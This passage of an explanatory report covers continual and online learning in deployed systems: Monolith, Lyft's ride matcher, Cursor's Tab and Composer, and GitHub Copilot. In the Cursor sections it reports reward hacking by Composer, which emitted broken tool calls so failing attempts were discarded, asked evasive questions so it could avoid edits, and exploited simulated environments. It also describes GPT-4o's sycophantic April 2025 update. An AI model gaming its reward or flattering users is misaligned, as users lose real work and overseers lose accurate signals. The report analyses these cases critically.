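| About 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Updating every hour instead of every five hours added 0.12 percentage points, and updating every half hour added another 0.02. These gains are close to what the simple sawtooth model predicts. The first change cuts the average age of the weights by two hours and the second by a quarter of an hour, so each hour of age removed adds 0.06 to 0.08 points. At that rate, updating every minute could add at most another 0.02 points.

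In this dataset, the frozen model lost accuracy quickly in the first few hours and more slowly over the rest of the two days. It was a day old on average, so if it had kept losing 0.06 points an hour, it would have been about 1.4 points behind the updated models. The actual gap was less than 0.4 points. The updated models had also trained on more data, so freshness may not explain the whole gap.

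Liu and colleagues also ran a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. Over seven days, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% compared with batch training, at least thirty times the relative gain on the public dataset. They do not say how often the batch model received new weights, so the result supports online training for that model but does not show how much each shorter interval between updates helped.

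Monolith updates some of its weights more often than others. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each user and each item, such as a video. These lists make up most of the model, which can take up several terabytes. The remaining weights are in the neural network that combines the lists into a prediction.

In any given minute, only a small share of users and items produce new data, so Monolith sends only the lists that have changed. If 100,000 lists of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, it sends about 400 megabytes. Monolith updates the network's other weights once a day, when traffic is lowest. The researchers noticed no obvious loss from running the older network weights with the newer lists, so parts of the same system can go stale at very different rates.

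Monolith's developers also found that losing recent updates did little harm. Monolith backs up its training weights once a day, so a machine failure can erase up to a day of learning. With 1,000 machines, 15 million daily users and a 0.01% daily failure rate, one machine would fail every ten days and lose a day's feedback from 15,000 users. Those users might notice, but average recommendation quality would hardly change. It makes sense to update the live model every minute but back it up only daily, because a delay in updating affects every user while a failure affects few.

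### Recognising conditions that come back

Frequent updates can also make a policy forget how to handle conditions that will return. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) presents an agent designed to avoid this. The main test case is a web service that distributes requests among several servers. If a server doesn't answer within a time limit, the service can send a copy of the request to another server and use whichever answer arrives first. A shorter limit speeds up more slow requests, but the extra copies can overload the servers.

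Every half second, the agent sets this limit to one of six values between 3 and 300 milliseconds or turns copying off. Its reward depends on how long the slowest 5% of requests take. The researchers simulated the servers but took the request patterns from a large web company's records.

*How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It*, a shorter paper on the same agent by Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, compared a policy trained in advance with policies each trained for one pattern of requests. Its 95th-percentile response time was 188% longer than theirs in one pattern and 38% longer in another. The policy trained in advance had learned from a different service's requests, so this is evidence of a poor match more than of ageing.

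The agent's detector classifies current conditions by how many requests arrive and how long they take to process. When it detects new conditions, the agent explores different time limits for a set period and trains a new policy. When it detects old conditions, the agent goes back to the policy it trained for them. Training on new conditions therefore leaves the old policies intact, whereas Rexp3 and MASTER have to relearn a returning pattern after a restart.

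A safety monitor can override the agent at any time. If a server has more than 50 requests waiting, the monitor turns copying off until every server has fewer than three waiting. Without this protection, delays during exploration could grow without limit.

Hamadanian and colleagues tested the agent, which keeps separate policies, on a day's requests whose volume rose and fell gradually. Even though these changes were slow, the agent reduced the slowest response times by 22% on average compared with a single policy that kept learning, and did up to twice as well. The single policy had explored when traffic was moderate, and later training only fine-tuned it, so it never learned how to handle very low or very high traffic.

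A more general change detector, which looked for any change in how the system responded, performed worse than the single policy. Engineers had not specified which measurements mattered, and real traffic varies so much from moment to moment that the detector could not separate gradual change from noise. The simpler detector worked because engineers had set it to monitor request rates and processing times. Performance did not suffer even when this detector misclassified conditions 10% of the time.

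The researchers also tried to prevent forgetting by training one policy on stored past experience. They tested four ways of storing it under three schedules of changing conditions. A small store dropped its examples of old conditions, and a large one held too few examples of new conditions. With the two combined, the policy learned new conditions well but forgot a rare one that returned after a long absence. With a separate store for each condition, it remembered the rare one but learned new conditions less well. None of the four methods was reliable under all three schedules.

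Their second test case was video streaming, with artificial connections for five groups of users. A single continually trained policy failed to beat the simple rule based on downloaded video. The agent with separate policies did beat the rule, and it performed about as well as policies trained for each group alone.

The training data probably explain the difference from Puffer, where one network from February worked for every viewer in August. Hamadanian and colleagues let each group stay active long enough for a policy to adapt to it completely before the next group arrived, whereas Fugu's two-week samples mixed many kinds of connections. When conditions in the web-service experiments switched 1,000 times as fast, the recent data contained all of them, and a single policy did as well as the separate ones if it could observe the current conditions. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on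 how narrow the recent data are, as well as on how much the world changes.

The agent has more control over when it learns than a system retrained on a schedule, but people still define what counts as a change. If the servers' hardware deteriorated without affecting either measurement, the detector would not start a new exploration. The evidence comes only from simulations, so it is weaker than the evidence from live readers on MSN and viewers on Puffer.

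Exploring only once per condition would not work for a news site either, because new stories keep arriving and nobody knows how popular they will be. MSN could explore all the time because a bad random headline usually loses one click, whereas a bad time limit can delay every request in a queue.

### Why some policies age faster than others

The MSN and Puffer policies seem to differ mainly in how long the information in their weights stays accurate. MSN's policy learned which stories attracted which readers on a particular day. By the next day, many of the stories were new, and a breaking event might have changed what people wanted to read. Fugu's network learned how the size of a video chunk and the state of a connection affect delivery time, a relationship that probably changes much more slowly than the news. Monolith contains both kinds of information and updates each on its own schedule.

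A policy's inputs can also protect it from going stale, as they did for Loon's balloon controller. When a viewer's connection slows, Fugu's inputs reflect the change within a few chunks, so the same weights produce a different prediction. On MSN, the inputs included a story's topic, but a label such as "politics" does not show whether a minister has just resigned or a committee has published a routine report. The policy can learn the difference only from new clicks.

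Even a policy with informative inputs can fail if the relationship between those inputs and the outcome changes. Dietmüller and colleagues give the example of new software that controls how fast computers send data across the internet. The same measurements could then lead to different delivery times. After such a sudden change, slow decay in earlier months would be a poor guide to future decay, and yearly retraining might leave viewers with bad predictions for a long time. Slow average decay is a reason to retrain less often, but not to stop monitoring performance.

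A loss was also easier to detect in the MSN experiment than in the Puffer one. A poor headline choice directly lowers the click rate, and MSN received thousands of requests a second. On Puffer, the planner and the video already downloaded could keep many small prediction errors from affecting playback, and most streams never stalled. Some of the apparent difference in ageing may therefore come from what the researchers measured.

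A busy news site that logs the probability of each choice may need only a few days of records to measure how fast its policy decays. Where failures are rare, as on Puffer, detecting a 10% difference may take years of viewing time.

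## Ride matching at Lyft: learning online from each match

When the ride-hailing company Lyft sends a driver to a rider, the driver ends up in another part of the city, which changes who is available for later riders. On MSN, a poor headline usually lost one click and didn't affect the next reader's choices. In 2021 Lyft introduced a matching system that accounts for the effect on later riders and learns from every match. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains how the system works and estimates that it brings in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

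### Which driver for which rider

The obvious rule, sending the nearest free driver, works badly when drivers are scarce. The nearest one may then be far away, and a driver who spends longer reaching each rider serves fewer riders. That leaves even fewer drivers free, so the next pickup takes even longer. Researchers call this cycle a wild goose chase.

Handling requests one at a time also wastes time. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, driver B is two minutes from the first rider and driver A is three minutes away. A second rider then appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. If B has already gone to the first rider, the two pickups take 12 minutes in total, whereas sending A to the first rider and B to the second would take 8.

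Lyft therefore gathers all open requests and free drivers every few seconds and matches them as a batch. Each possible pair of rider i and driver j has a weight w(i, j), and an optimisation program chooses the pairs with the largest

sum of w(i, j) over the chosen pairs,

with at most one driver per rider and one rider per driver. If the weights reward only short pickups, the program ignores where each trip will leave the driver. The new system kept this procedure and changed the weights.

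### What a driver's position is worth

The new weights depend on V(s), the amount that an average free driver in state s, a particular place and time, will go on to earn before logging off. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am earns $300 and another earns $150, the value of that state is $225. The weight of a match is the extra money the driver can expect from accepting it:

w = expected fare + (1 − p) × (γᵈ × V(destination) − V(current position)),

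where p is the chance of a cancellation, d is the length of the trip, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later earnings count for less.

Suppose a driver downtown could take either of two riders. One would pay $20 to go to the airport, and the other $24 to go to a quiet suburb. A free driver is worth $100 downtown, $100 at the airport and $80 in the suburb. Both trips take just over half an hour, for which γᵈ is 0.95, and nobody cancels. The weights are

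airport: 20 + 0.95 × 100 − 100 = $15

suburb: 24 + 0.95 × 80 − 100 = $0.

The cheaper trip is the better match, because the driver will probably find another rider at the airport.

Once the system has made a match, it updates the value of the place the driver is leaving:

new V(s) = old V(s) + α × (fare + γᵈ × V(destination) − old V(s)).

With a step size α of 0.1, the airport match raises the downtown value from $100 to 100 + 0.1 × 15 = $101.50, and the next batch uses the new value. This is a temporal-difference update, like those used to train TD-Gammon, but Lyft keeps making these updates while the system is in use. The system also makes an update when a driver gets no match. It treats the four seconds of waiting as a trip with no fare, which lowers the value slightly.

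Lyft calculates each value as a weighted sum of numbers for map squares, times of day and vehicle types, because a separate value for every place and moment would leave many entries with hardly any data. With the weighted sum, a trip from one street also adjusts the values of nearby streets. Three members of the team, Han, Lee and Martin, gave the details in a 2022 paper. A neural network could also represent the values, but Azagirre and colleagues considered it too opaque for such a critical part of the business.

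### How the matches change the market

Behdin and colleagues present Lyft as a case where drift comes mainly from the agent's own actions. In the example above, if the system keeps sending drivers to the airport, they start to queue there. Suppose 50 of them wait for ten minutes, and each four-second wait multiplies future earnings by 0.9999. The resulting 7,500 small updates lower the airport's value from $100 to about $93, and the weight of the $20 airport trip falls from $15 to about $8. With frozen values, the system would keep scoring that trip at $15 while the queue grew.

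Lyft observed a slower version of this effect in its own markets. After engineers switched on the new policy, most measures of the market took two to three hours to settle. Azagirre and colleagues explain that the system can move drivers only by matching them with riders who are going the right way. Even if it learns that downtown New York needs more drivers, it can send them there only when riders request trips that end there. Each match has a small effect on the supply of drivers, and these effects build up over hours.

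The values also respond to outside changes. In Miami, they started the week of New Year's Eve near the previous week's level, rose well above it when demand grew and drivers became scarce, and returned to it in the last two days.

Researchers at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi tested such responses in a simulator (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Value Function is All You Need*). They added 300 requests in one small area over four minutes, as might happen after a concert. The value to a driver of being there rose, then returned to normal as drivers served the extra riders. When the researchers added drivers instead, the value fell, most of all at the centre of the area.

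### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

In an ordinary A/B test, Lyft would use the new policy to match half its riders and the old policy to match the other half at the same time. But both halves would share drivers. If the new policy moved drivers to better places, riders matched by the old policy would benefit too, and the test would understate the improvement.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose 120 riders, 60 in each group, request rides when only 100 drivers are available, and the new policy's only effect is to serve its own group first. All 60 of its riders get a driver, but only 40 of the others do. The test shows a success rate of 100% for the new policy's group and 67% for the other, yet giving the new policy to everyone would still leave 20 people without a ride.

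A switchback experiment avoids this by applying one policy to a whole market for a while, then the other. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate their design with one-hour periods. In the first week, they randomly choose which policy runs first in each pair of hours, and the other runs second. In the second week, they reverse every assignment, so that each policy runs once at, for example, 8 am on a Monday. Each region has its own random schedule.

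The team spent a month switching the new policy on and off in every region where Lyft operated. At the start of each period, drivers were still where the previous policy had left them, so the team discarded data from around each switch. Because the market took two to three hours to settle, measuring its settled state required periods of more than four hours, which is unusually long for Lyft. A week has 168 one-hour periods but at most 42 four-hour ones, so the experiment had to run longer to detect a given effect.

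### What improved

The share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver was 13% lower than under the old system. Riders cancelled 3% fewer requests, and the share of completed rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Azagirre and colleagues report improvements in dense, busy regions and in smaller ones, but they give only the combined figures, without margins of error.

Lyft used internal models to extrapolate from the experiment's results to a yearly gain of over $30 million in revenue and millions of additional rides. Since Lyft was providing hundreds of millions of rides a year, the increase in rides was probably around 1%.

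There is less evidence on pickup times and driver use. Behdin and colleagues list both among the improvements, but Azagirre and colleagues publish no measurement of either. They say that drivers became more available, which led to shorter waits and lower prices. In Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a "Win-Win-Win"* (2023), Sébastien Martin, a member of the team, attributes the gains to drivers being "better utilized", since the number of people using Lyft had not grown. This is plausible, because completing more rides with the same drivers would mean less idle or empty driving, but he does not say how much less.

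### Would frozen values have done as well?

Lyft's old system ignored how each match affected later ones. The new system considered drivers' future earnings and kept updating its estimates of them. The experiment measured the combined effect of both changes, so it cannot show how much of the $30 million came from continued learning.

Lyft could have tested whether continued learning mattered by adding a third policy to the switchback schedule, with the same formula for the weights but a frozen copy of the learned values. Azagirre and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They call the result a testimony to the strength of online reinforcement learning, and Behdin and colleagues credit the system's ability to adapt. But the system it was compared with neither learned nor looked ahead, so the comparison does not establish either claim.

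A good frozen copy of the learned values might have captured much of the gain. In one San Francisco neighbourhood, the values rose and fell every day, usually peaked at weekends, and differed from one week to the next. A fixed table with an entry for each hour of the week could reproduce the daily and weekly patterns, including the queue that forms at the airport every Monday morning. It would miss differences between weeks, such as those in Miami at New Year. Lyft began the project in early 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted the usual supply and demand, so a fixed table would probably have done worse then than in a more normal year.

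The nearest published comparison seems to be the simulation study by Tang and colleagues, which replayed weekdays and weekends in three cities from DiDi's records. One method, CVNet, learned its values from past trips and then kept its network fixed, although the network's inputs included current supply and demand. Another, Polar Bear, learned only from the trips in the simulation. The researchers' own method, V1D3, learned during the day but at certain times mixed its values with values learned from past data:

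new V = ω × current V + (1 − ω) × V from past data for that time of day,

where ω sets the balance. The mixing helps with changes that happen every day, such as the end of the morning rush, which a learner without past data has to discover afresh. The table gives the average gain over a myopic matcher across the six combinations of city and type of day.

| Method | Drivers' total income | Requests answered | Requests completed |
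|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values from past data (CVNet) | +1.1% | +4.5% | +1.5% |
| Live learning only (Polar Bear) | +4.2% | +0.6% | −0.5% |
| Both (V1D3) | +5.4% | +3.0% | +1.7% |

Live learning increased drivers' income but did little for riders unless it was combined with past data. In the city where drivers were scarcest, live learning alone led to about 3% to 4% fewer completed ride requests than the myopic matcher. These results support combining live and past data more than they support learning from live data alone.

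The comparison still does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the three methods also differ in their training and inputs. A cleaner test would run V1D3 with its live updates switched off. The simulation also used copies of past ride requests, so riders could not respond to better service by ordering more rides.

### Trusting a matcher that changes itself

Azagirre and colleagues name distrust as one reason companies rarely use online reinforcement learning in critical operations. "You give away a lot of control," Martin told Kellogg Insight. The team needed more than a year to find a version that beat the old system, and Martin considers even two months a long time at a technology company.

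Some of the difficulty was technical. Lyft may reassign a driver who is already on the way to a rider, or match one who is still carrying another passenger. Many drivers can also provide several types of ride. An early version overlooked some of these complications and recommended poor matches in many cases.

A system that keeps learning also complicates other teams' experiments. If the pricing team tests a new discount, it wants everything else to stay the same, but the matcher will adjust to any change in demand that the discount causes. The pricing team then cannot easily separate the effect of the discount from that of the new matches. Martin also worried that people will find the system harder to improve once they no longer understand what it is doing.

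### Live learning and weekly retraining at other companies

DiDi deployed a ride-matching system that learns online at about the same time as Lyft did. The system, described in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022), updates the value of each location from current requests and matches. Lyft claims the first ride-matching algorithm that learns in real time, and DiDi claims the first such system in a major international market.

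According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DiDi tested its system for two weeks in five cities, alternating with the existing policy every three hours. Drivers' income rose by 1.3% on average, mostly because of gains in the larger cities, and was flat or slightly lower in the smallest ones. Small cities may produce too few trips to keep the values up to date, a possibility Tang and colleagues had raised. If DiDi's markets took as long to settle as Lyft's, the test may also have understated the benefit, because much of each three-hour period would have passed before the new policy had its full effect.

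*Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a neural network that Uber retrains every week to estimate drivers' values from completed trips and idle time. Uber's engineers considered live learning difficult because matching decisions affect people directly and the algorithm has to be stable. Between retrainings, they compare the network's estimates with what drivers earned. If the estimates get worse, the matching system automatically relies on them less, which limits the damage from a stale model without requiring a new one.

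In Uber's switchback tests, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%. DiDi's larger income gain is not evidence that live learning is better, since the two companies started from different systems in different cities. Uber now uses the weekly values in more than 400 cities. Its engineers are also exploring real-time updates, because the full effect of a match may appear only hours later.

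DiDi's more recent papers describe a different kind of matcher. *GenMatch* (2026), which tests a new method on data from five of DiDi's international cities, describes the deployed system as predicting the outcome of each possible match and combining the predictions with a hand-crafted formula. The paper uses V1D3 only for comparison. *ProfiLLM* (2026) also describes a production formula, which weighs the order's value, pickup cost, and the chances of acceptance and cancellation. DiDi may still learn values live in other markets, but these papers make it doubtful that live learning has become its standard method.

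Lyft has also worked on the problem of drivers who turn down rides. In *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*, Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) study a switch to offering each ride to several drivers at once instead of one at a time. They write that Lyft scores matches by predicted pickup time, trip duration, pay, driver utilisation and other factors. Their description is simplified, so it is unclear whether these factors still include values learned live. In their simulations, offering a ride to several drivers shortened the time to a match and increased the number of completed matches. But it also ties up every driver who receives the offer until the system resolves it, so holding back some offers can serve more riders in the long run.

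## Code assistants at Cursor: new weights every few hours

Lyft's matcher learns by adjusting the estimated value of places and times. Cursor, a code editor made by Anysphere, has applied live learning to language models, the neural networks that generate text and code. Its Tab product suggests a programmer's next edit, and its Composer product carries out whole tasks on request. Both have received new weights several times a day, trained on how users responded to the previous version.

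### When Tab should suggest nothing

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit. It may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has many records of accepted and rejected suggestions.

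Unwanted suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code does not reveal what the programmer will do next. Tab therefore has to learn when to show nothing. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

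Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive average reward only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. At 40%, the average reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15, so Tab should show nothing. More generally, rewards of 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection put the threshold at c. Cursor could make Tab less intrusive by raising c to 0.4, which would mean rewards of 0.6 and −0.4.

This simplified reward ignores what a suggestion contains, so a single closing bracket earns as much as ten finished lines. Tab's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. GitHub, whose assistant Copilot competes with Cursor, had a similar problem. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on acceptance rates can favour many short, simple suggestions. Its engineers therefore also began to optimise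 for other measures, including how many suggested characters users accept and keep.

Another way to avoid unwanted suggestions is to filter them. Jain cites Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that Copilot scored each situation with a small statistical model that had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead changed the suggestion model itself, because that model had already learned far more about code than such a filter could use.

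### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. Tab chooses its output partly at random, so it tries different suggestions in similar situations. Training then makes outputs with positive rewards more probable and outputs with negative rewards less probable. The weights change in proportion to

the average of [reward × gradient of log(probability of the output)].

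The gradient shows how to change each weight to make the output more likely. A reward of 0.75 moves the weights in that direction, and a reward of −0.25 moves them a third as far in the opposite direction.

Suppose Tab shows a certain kind of suggestion 100 times and users accept it 40 times. The 40 acceptances contribute 30 units towards showing it and the 60 rejections contribute 15 units against, so Tab will show it more often. With only 10 acceptances, the totals are 7.5 units for and 22.5 against, so Tab will show it less often. Tab can learn the 25% threshold this way without explicitly calculating the chance of acceptance.

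The calculation is correct only if the average covers outputs from the current policy, in the proportions in which that policy produces them. Researchers call such data on-policy. As soon as an update changes the weights, all existing records come from an older policy. For example, if the old version often suggested a faulty loop and the update has almost eliminated it, the old records still contain thousands of rejections of that loop but little about what the new version suggests instead.

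MSN's Decision Service dealt with a similar mismatch by dividing each reward by the probability of the choice. That worked for choosing among a few dozen stories, but a code suggestion consists of many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). If a new version is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each of 50 tokens, it is about 11 times as likely (1.05⁵⁰) to produce the whole suggestion. Correcting for such differences would let a few records dominate the update.

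Cursor instead releases the new version and collects fresh data. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million in that time.

Cursor's training method would require frequent updates even if programmers' habits never changed, whereas MSN needed them because the news kept changing.

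The Tab model that Cursor trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer that they did not want. For example, if they had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 75, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject about 54.

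### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor added training on live use because engineers can simulate a computer accurately, but find it much harder to simulate the person who instructs Composer and reacts to its work.

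Simulations can also teach a model habits that are useless elsewhere. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and that it then tries tricks that earn a higher reward in the simulation.

Each cycle of live training begins with the editor recording how users respond to the current checkpoint. Once Cursor has collected billions of tokens from these interactions, software converts them into rewards, which the training program uses to update all the weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint for regressions, meaning tasks on which it has become worse. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and users' responses to it become the data for the next cycle.

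The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. This keeps the training data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would be harder and could push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

One of the tests is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code and has a description of only 390 characters. Typical tasks in two well-known public benchmarks require changing 7 to 10 lines and have much longer descriptions.

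These tests can stop a badly broken update, but they probably cannot show whether a small update improves Composer. If users normally keep 70% of its edits, distinguishing an improvement of 0.1 percentage points from chance would take roughly 1.7 million edits from each version. Jackson and colleagues describe live feedback as noisy, which is why each update uses so much data. Some updates may make Composer slightly worse even if updates improve it on average.

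Frequent updates also mean moving a lot of data, since Composer 2 has about a trillion weights. While training it in simulation, Cursor repeatedly had to update the weights on computers in several regions. It sent only the differences from the previous version, which compressed to a few gigabytes. ByteDance's Monolith similarly sent only the lists that had changed.

### Broken tool calls and evasive questions

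Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues consider it a greater risk in live training, because the model can learn to exploit a mistake in any part of the system that collects responses and converts them into rewards. They describe two cases.

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples gave it no negative reward.

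To see why this worked, suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example contributes 0, which is a better result. Broken calls could become more common even though training never rewarded them directly, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one. When a penalty makes a failed attempt less probable, other outputs become more probable.

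Tab's reward also includes an option worth zero, which Cursor intended Tab to use when a suggestion was unlikely to help. For Composer, however, engineers had created the zero unintentionally through the way they cleaned the data. They fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem or how often it happened.

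The other case was harder to recognise because the behaviour is sometimes useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Because of a flaw in the reward function, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, however rare edits became. Cursor could not penalise every question, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

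Jackson and colleagues do not describe the flaw, but a reward of 0 for an edit that the user keeps, −1 for a rejected edit and 0 for a question would have this effect. Even an edit with a 95% chance of being kept would earn less on average than a question. Tab's simplified reward avoids this because any suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance earns more on average than silence.

Without intervention, the rate of editing falls steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the problem by monitoring Composer's behaviour and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

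Tests that compare each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss this kind of problem. If every update reduced editing by 1%, no single step would look alarming, but after a week of updates every five hours, Composer would make 29% fewer edits. Comparing new checkpoints with a fixed older one would reveal the decline sooner.

Reward hacking also occurs without live users. An early version of GitHub's completion model added too many comments to code because its training favoured longer completions, so engineers introduced penalties for unnecessary comments. During training in simulation, Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal, and Cursor's researchers sometimes added rewards to correct such behaviour.

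Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live training because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark and each attempt is in effect a bug report. This is only partly convincing, because users' dissatisfaction has to affect the reward or reach an engineer. Users will certainly notice an assistant that asks questions instead of writing code, but in the case of the broken tool calls, Cursor was discarding the examples that contained the evidence.

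### What people still have to do

Behdin and colleagues cite Cursor to support the case for agents that keep learning while in use. Cursor's loop removes much of the human work in retraining, since nobody has to notice a decline and order a retraining. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person approves each release.

But training Composer for longer would have made both faults more common, because broken calls and evasive questions improved the measured reward. People no longer had to update the policy themselves, but they had to check what it was being trained to do, recognise that the behaviour was bad, find the mistake and change how Cursor calculated or collected the reward.

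Frequent updates leave less time for that work. If a fault takes 30 updates to become serious, engineers have about six days to find it with updates every five hours, and two and a half years with monthly updates. But a company that can release a checkpoint in five hours can also deliver a correction quickly.

Cursor has staff who watch how Composer behaves and can change its reward. Behdin and colleagues see the strongest case for continual learning in settings that include other planets, but people would be slow to notice that an agent there had learned the wrong thing.

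### What Cursor's A/B tests measured

Cursor reported three results from A/B tests of its live training on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

An ordinary A/B test is suitable here because Cursor's users do not compete with one another for a shared resource, as Lyft's riders do for drivers. However, these are the company's own figures, and it has not published the number of users, the length of the tests, the margins of error or the underlying rates. If users previously kept 70% of edits, a relative increase of 2.28% would be a small improvement, to about 71.6%.

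The first two measures also seem close to what the training rewards, so they show that the loop improved roughly what it was designed to improve, but not necessarily that users got more work done. An agent that avoids difficult edits can have a larger share of its edits accepted while leaving users with more to do themselves. Publishing the number of edits or completed tasks alongside these figures would help rule this out.

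The tests also do not isolate the effect of frequent updates. Cursor could measure that effect by training a second model on the same kind of live feedback but releasing new weights only once a week. It could measure staleness by freezing one copy for several months and seeing how far it fell behind. Cursor has published neither comparison. Composer might keep most of the gain if live training ran for a few weeks and then stopped, much as Tesauro trained TD-Gammon and then switched off learning for its matches.

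### Copilot's slower releases

GitHub updates the model behind a similar product less often. Its "next edit suggestions" feature, like Tab, predicts what a programmer will change next. GitHub launched it one February and released three major model updates by the end of that year.

GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. Pull requests leave out the unfinished code and abandoned attempts along the way, so the model was too cautious and performed worse than a general language model. GitHub then recorded the editing sessions of volunteers within the company and trained the model on those. Later it added reinforcement learning, in which a large language model graded suggestions against written criteria. Engineers regularly examine the suggestions and update the criteria.

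GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month but releases very few. It first runs targeted tests on each candidate, and engineers at GitHub and Microsoft then use it in their daily work. GitHub then A/B tests the most promising candidates on a small percentage of real requests.

The table compares the three updates with Tab's. The last column is the product of the changes in suggestions shown and acceptance rate, assuming that GitHub and Cursor report relative changes.

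| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |

The results of Copilot's May and November updates look much like Tab's, with users seeing far fewer suggestions but accepting about as many as before. GitHub achieved this partly by adding more examples in which the right action was to make no edit. Copilot's results show that an assistant can learn to be less intrusive without live updates throughout the day. We can't tell from these figures which company's method is better, because the two products started from different models.

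Copilot's history also provides weak evidence that such models don't go stale quickly. Over the summer GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the model from May. If that model had gone stale quickly, newer training data should have given the candidates a growing advantage. But GitHub was also trying new designs and training methods, so some candidates may have failed for reasons unrelated to the age of the data.

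A frozen code model has some protection from drift because its input includes the code the user is working on. For example, it can follow a project's naming style without having seen the project in training. It is less protected against changes in programming languages and software libraries. GitHub trained its separate completion model on code from almost ten million projects, partly so it would know recent versions of the interfaces programmers use.

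The staged process gives people a chance to notice bad behaviour before the public sees it. An engineer who spent a day with a candidate that kept asking evasive questions would probably complain. But the process also delays improvements, and users waited about six months for the one that followed the May release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model that is updated only occasionally can also learn the wrong thing from users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

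OpenAI explained on 2 May that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process did not test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

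The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If people like flattery, a flattering model will score well on both. During staged testing, people who had used the model did warn OpenAI, but the company gave more weight to users' approval.

Code offers somewhat better protection, because a programmer who accepts a bad edit may later find that the program does not work and remove the edit. Cursor can capture this by measuring which edits remain in the code, if it waits long enough before checking. Counting messages from dissatisfied users offers less protection, because a confident and agreeable reply may satisfy the user for a while even if the code is wrong.

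### Cursor's later models

Cursor continued to make larger, occasional releases alongside live training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company trained that model from the same pretrained model as Composer 1, with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Composer 2, released in March 2026, started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had made public. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation that went into Composer 2.

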